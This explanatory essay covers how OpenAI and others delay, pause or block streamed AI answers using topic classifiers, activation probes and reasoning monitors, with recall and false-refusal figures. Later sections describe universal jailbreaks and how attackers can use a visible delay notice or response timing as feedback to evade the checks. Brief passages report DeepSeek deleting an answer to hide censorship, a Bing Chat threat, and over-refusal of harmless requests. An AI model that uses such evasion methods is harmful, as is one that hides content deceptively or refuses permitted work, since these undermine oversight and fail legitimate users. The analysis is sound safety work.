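When a chatbot censors political content, readers can benefit from seeing the answer removed. In the answer to NBC News' question about the Great Firewall that DeepSeek did not delete, it praised the system and never mentioned censorship or foreign criticism. A reader who saw only that answer would have had no sign that anything was missing. The answer that DeepSeek deleted had described the censorship, and the deletion gave readers an example of it.

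A buffer would have kept the erased answers off the screen in both products. Lazar would not have seen Bing Chat's threat, but DeepSeek's censorship would have been more effective and harder to notice. Reducing exposure is therefore an improvement only when the filter enforces a good rule.

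## How OpenAI delays only the answers it suspects

Azure's default buffer makes every user wait so that the service can catch a few harmful answers. OpenAI streams most answers at once and holds back only those that look suspicious, mainly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It may delay a whole answer because of the user's record, run an extra check on a request about a risky subject, or pause an answer partway through. If the check clears the answer, a false alarm only delays it, but most of the delays affect people who work in these fields.

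### Delayed streaming for users with a suspicious record

In its guide to safety checks for developers, OpenAI describes "delayed streaming" as a first, mild response to a user who may be breaking its policies. OpenAI runs additional checks before it returns the answer. If the answer passes, it starts to stream; otherwise, the request stops and the user sees no text.

The guide refers to checks before returning "the full response", which suggests a full hold. In the running example of a 400-token answer, the user would wait 5.1 seconds for the first words instead of 0.01. A check on the request alone would be quicker but would miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. OpenAI advises developers to show a loading spinner during the delay. Without one, users might think the product had broken.

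To delay one person instead of everyone who uses a developer's product, OpenAI has to tell that product's users apart. Developers can choose to include a safety identifier in each request. This code stays the same for each user and doesn't reveal who they are. In clear cases of abuse, OpenAI blocks the identifier completely, and it currently can't unblock one. If risky requests continue for a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the developer's whole organization.

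Because the delay depends on the user, it could also affect harmless requests. A student who asked worrying questions about toxins last week might have to wait today for help with an essay. OpenAI says it currently acts on suspicious biological or chemical activity, but it does not say how long a user stays under suspicion or whether the delay covers other subjects.

### Extra checks on biology and cybersecurity requests

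By July 2026, OpenAI was also warning ordinary users about delays. *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covers ChatGPT, the API (the service for developers) and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An automated check can delay some responses about biology and cybersecurity. If a response is safe, it continues after the check. Otherwise, OpenAI may withhold it.

In June, OpenAI said the notice in Codex reads, "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time." The notice also offers a retry with a faster model that may be less capable. Users can therefore choose whether to wait, which they cannot do with Anthropic's automatic fallback.

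If OpenAI withholds the answer, it suggests asking again with a narrower scope. It advises security researchers to focus on a defensive goal and leave out unnecessary details of an attack, and biologists to leave out unnecessary procedural details. This helps someone who asked for more than they needed, but not a researcher whose question is about the procedure itself. OpenAI tells people whose legitimate requests are repeatedly blocked to contact its support staff with the exact message, the time and the model they used.

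### Pausing an answer partway through

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the June announcement of a new family of models, describes a third kind of delay. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk case, generation may pause while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the July release, confirms this and explains how it works:

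1. Activation classifiers, a kind of probe, read the model's internal activations as it writes.
2. If the pattern suggests that the model is about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user.
3. A separate check decides whether the content is harmful.
4. If it is, the system blocks the answer. If not, the stream resumes.

Two of the three GPT-5.6 models have this safeguard: Sol, the most capable, and Terra, a cheaper one. Luna, the cheapest, doesn't. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company kept the safeguard for Astra, a more powerful model released in September. Later that month it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models of those names, so of these two, presumably only GPT-6 Sol pauses suspicious answers.

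Both system cards say the pauses are limited to "higher risk use cases" but don't list them. Neither description of the system says how long a pause lasts, how often pauses occur, or what happens to text already on the screen. The June announcement says disallowed output won't reach the user, but a stream that can "resume" must have started, so the user may already have the beginning of the answer. If the page leaves that text in place after a block, the result is the same as a cutoff on Claude.

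A pause in the middle of an answer may bother readers less than a delay at the start. Suppose the classifier pauses the example answer at token 160, after two seconds, for a check that takes three seconds. The user has received 120 words and, at 240 words a minute, has read eight of them. The rest would take another 28 seconds to read, so someone reading from the top wouldn't run out of text during the check. If the classifier pauses the answer at token 10, the reader runs out in less than two seconds. A later pause is easier on the reader, but more of a harmful answer will already be on the screen.

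The pause delays the end of the answer only if the model also stops writing. OpenAI wrote in June that generation pauses, while the July system card mentions only pausing the stream to the user. In the example, the answer finishes at 8 seconds if the model stops, but at 5 seconds, the same time as the check, if it keeps writing. The system would then still have to check the text written during the first check.

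The classifier also has to react quickly. OpenAI planned to offer Sol to some customers at up to 750 tokens a second. At that speed, a classifier that took a tenth of a second to react would let through 75 tokens in that time, compared with 8 in the running example.

### A fast topic classifier and a slower reasoning model

The reasoning model that reviews suspicious answers is part of a monitor that OpenAI uses for all conversations with the GPT-5.6 models. In the first stage, fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. On Sol and Terra, some of these classifiers read the model's activations, and the rest are updated versions of classifiers OpenAI used for earlier models. If any classifier flags the conversation, it goes to the second stage.

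The second stage is a language model trained to reason about safety. It compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For example, a question about how a virus enters a cell would probably trigger the topic classifier, but the reasoning model should recognize textbook biology and let the answer through. But it should block help with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus, because OpenAI restricts that kind of help for ordinary users.

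The system card describes a pause only for answers flagged by activation classifiers in high-risk cases. It doesn't specify whether other answers wait for the second stage or keep streaming during the review. If they keep streaming, the user can see text that the reasoning model later blocks.

OpenAI tested the two stages together and reported their recall, the share of high-risk cases they flagged:

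| What the monitor flagged | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| The model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are higher than the other two, so they presumably include every case in which the monitor flagged either the prompt or the answer. If so, the monitor caught more than nine in ten of those cases from the prompt alone. OpenAI could hold those answers before the first word appears, so the user would see nothing harmful.

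Checking the answer as well as the prompt adds little in cybersecurity, where 19% of cases escaped both checks. If the misses were independent, only about 5% would have, so the monitor seems to miss the prompt and the answer in largely the same cases.

The test cases were deliberately difficult. Some were borderline examples from real traffic, some came from OpenAI's investigations of misuse, and others were artificial, so the monitor may catch a different share of harmful requests in ordinary use. OpenAI doesn't report a false-alarm rate with these figures, which makes them hard to interpret. OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models, but doesn't say how much of that activity was actually harmful.

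The closest thing to a false-alarm rate comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested the models with their safeguards on. OpenAI reports the results:

| Model | Requests refused that SecureBio wanted refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra refused more of the requests it was supposed to refuse, but it also refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. The figures include answers in which the model itself avoided the question, so they don't show how many refusals came from the monitor. They also don't count harmless answers that arrived late, the usual drawback of a selective hold.

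### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 (1 in 1,000) are harmful. The first stage flags 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, and the product holds the answer to every flagged request until the second stage has checked it in full. The product therefore holds the answers to 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, or about 1.1% of all answers. About 91% of the held answers are to harmless requests.

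If each hold lasts 5.1 seconds, the average wait rises by only 0.06 seconds, but the entire delay falls on the 1.1% of requests that are held. Those requests wait about an hour and a half in total, compared with about 140 hours if the product held every answer.

Suppose the second stage blocks 95% of the harmful answers it receives and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. It stops about 90 harmful answers and 50 harmless ones. About 10 harmful answers reach users in full, half because the first stage missed them and half because the second stage did. The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses, which is a reason to make the first stage more sensitive:

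| First stage | Answers held | Harmless share of held answers | Average added wait | Harmful answers never held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, with 1% false alarms | 1,094 | 91% | 0.06 s | 5 |
| Catches 99%, with 3% false alarms | 3,096 | 97% | 0.16 s | 1 |

The more sensitive version lets four fewer harmful answers through unchecked, but delays about 2,000 more harmless ones. The second stage would also wrongly block about 150 harmless answers instead of 50. That tradeoff seems reasonable for blocking help with a biological weapon, but not for blocking mild profanity.

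A slow second stage would make the holds much longer. Na measured about 10 seconds per verdict for one reasoning guard. With a guard that slow, users whose answers were held would wait 15 seconds, but the average wait would rise by only 0.16 seconds with the first version. OpenAI's reasoning model may be faster or slower.

The example also leaves out the time the first stage takes, which delays every user if it runs before the answer starts. If this took 0.02 seconds, it would add about a third as much to the average wait as the holds do. OpenAI says it cut its API's time to the first token by nearly 45% through several changes, including faster safety classifiers, but it doesn't say how much of that gain came from the classifiers.

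### Who does the waiting

In practice, the first stage flags requests by topic, so false alarms fall mostly on people who work on those topics. Suppose 1,000 of the harmless requests in the example come from biologists and security researchers, and the first stage flags 90% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. The total is still 999 false alarms, but a biologist who asks 40 questions a day would wait 36 times a day, for about three minutes in all, while someone who asks 40 questions a day about cooking would wait less than once every three weeks.

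A researcher who keeps seeing the notice may start to avoid legitimate questions, and the total delay of three minutes a day doesn't measure that harm. Tan and colleagues found that people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated answers no lower than people who waited 2, which suggests the delay alone may be tolerable, but nobody in that experiment had to wait because a safety system suspected them.

For many security researchers, refusals are a bigger problem than delays. OpenAI tested Astra on writing proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a software flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted defenders. OpenAI still monitors people in its access programs, so they may have to wait for some answers.

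According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI can also make Astra refuse a broader range of requests from users it considers high-risk. Such a user could wait through a hold and then be refused an answer that Astra would give somebody else.

Long agent tasks give the classifiers many chances to make a mistake. If an agent took 200 steps and each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the task would have about an 87% chance of being held at least once. A few holds would barely matter in an hour-long task, but a single wrong block could end it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

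### Agents that act while the check runs

Astra also has a monitor for actions the model takes that the user didn't ask for, such as deleting files or sending private data. It reads the model's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. Unbuffered streaming with a cutoff has the same weakness, but here the user may lose a file rather than see a bad sentence.

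When the monitor finds a serious problem, it can pause or end the task. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may ask users to review the action and decide whether to continue. Tasks run through the API stop instead. For some API requests, the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation, because the requests contain nothing that links one step to the next.

Holding each action until it passes a check would prevent more damage but slow down every agent. A selective hold could work here too, letting an agent read files freely but checking before it deletes one. DefenseClaw already holds tool calls until they pass inspection.

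### What the first stage misses

If the first stage doesn't flag a harmful answer, the user receives it without delay. OpenAI argues that one miss matters less than it might seem, because building a weapon or attacking a well-defended network takes many steps. If an attack needed help with five steps and the monitor missed each one independently 19.4% of the time, its overall miss rate for cybersecurity cases, the attacker would get through all five less than once in 3,000 attempts.

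But misses aren't independent if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many different requests. OpenAI searched for these automatically and tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. A model under this attack completed 83% of the tasks with blocking off. It completed 10% with the safeguards on and none after OpenAI improved them.

OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it learned about, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. An attacker using such a jailbreak might never trigger a hold, even though holds delay security researchers with honest questions.

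### What a visible delay gives away

The institute's testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. The notice in Codex gives attackers a little of this feedback. If it appears, they know something in the request triggered a check and can reword the request until the notice no longer appears.

Removing the notice wouldn't fully solve this, because attackers can time the responses. A five-second delay would be easy to spot in the running example, but it would be harder to spot with a model that reasons for an unpredictable time before answering. OpenAI could disguise its holds by delaying harmless answers at random, but delaying another 1% of answers would nearly double the total waiting time in the invented example.

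Making repeated attempts risky is probably better. OpenAI reviews accounts that often trigger its monitors and can restrict or ban them. An attacker who tests twenty versions of a request may lose the account before finding one that works. These penalties are less effective against someone who can easily open new accounts, so OpenAI asks developers to stop blocked users from returning under a new name.

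The notice helps honest users by explaining the delay and letting them switch to a faster model. OpenAI also tells them that an additional check doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule. Attackers could learn much of the same information by timing the responses, so hiding the notice would mostly hurt users whose answers are harmless.
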